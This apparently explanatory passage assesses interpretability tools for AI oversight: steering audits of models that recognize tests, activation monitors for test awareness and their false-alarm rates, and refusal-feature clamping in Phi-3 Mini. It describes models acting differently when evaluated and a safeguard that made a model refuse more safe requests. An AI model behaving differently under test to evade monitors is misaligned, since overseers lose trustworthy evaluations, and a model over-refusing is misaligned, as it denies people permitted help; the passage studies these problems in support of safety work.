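Using several checks helps only if they miss different problems. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous models will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but they could still miss 10% if both fail on models that recognize tests. A steering audit is most useful as an additional check if it catches the dangerous models that ordinary tests miss, and its users need to show that it does.

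### Audits, monitors and permanent safeguards

An auditor can check whether the intervention works on the test prompts, but the conclusion that the steered model in the test behaves like the unsteered model in real use has to generalize. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a way to check this. The researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Because they knew how the model behaved in deployment, they could confirm that steering during a test revealed that behaviour.

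This is the right kind of evidence, but it concerns a coding habit that the researchers trained into the model. An auditor would want the same result for harmful behaviour and for awareness that arose without such training. The steering should also have a larger effect than several kinds of control with equal side effects, in more than one type of scenario. For the most serious cases, there may be nothing to compare the steered behaviour with, because Anthropic lacks a reliable source of transcripts from real use with stakes as high as those in its tests.

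A monitoring aid alerts someone when a feature's activity is high, so the activity must keep tracking the problem on new text. An intervention can help show that the model uses the signal, but not that the monitor will detect every case. Independent measures of the same thing should also agree, but so far they agree only weakly. Anthropic found only a weak correlation between a linear probe for awareness of being tested and judgments based on a tool that describes activations in words. In Mythos 5, the correlations between three such measures were positive but small.

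False alarms are another difficulty. In ordinary coding work by Anthropic's staff, the tool that describes activations detected awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns. At that rate, a million ordinary turns would produce about 2,600 alerts. If the million also contained ten real cases and the monitor caught them all, about one alert in 260 would be real. So many false alarms may be acceptable if another system can review the alerts with little effort, but not if each alert blocks a user.

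A permanent safeguard has to meet the highest standard because it acts on every user's prompts, including those of attackers looking for its failures. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested such a safeguard by clamping refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Clamping made the model refuse more safe requests and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

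Developers of a safeguard would need to measure such costs on ordinary use and show that the benefit survives attacks by people who know how the intervention works. They would also need to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model. Running three million tests without a failure would be impractical for most teams, and would still provide little evidence about attacks that nobody has invented. To address those attacks, developers would need a mechanistic explanation that correctly predicts where the intervention fails, or other safeguards that still work when it fails.
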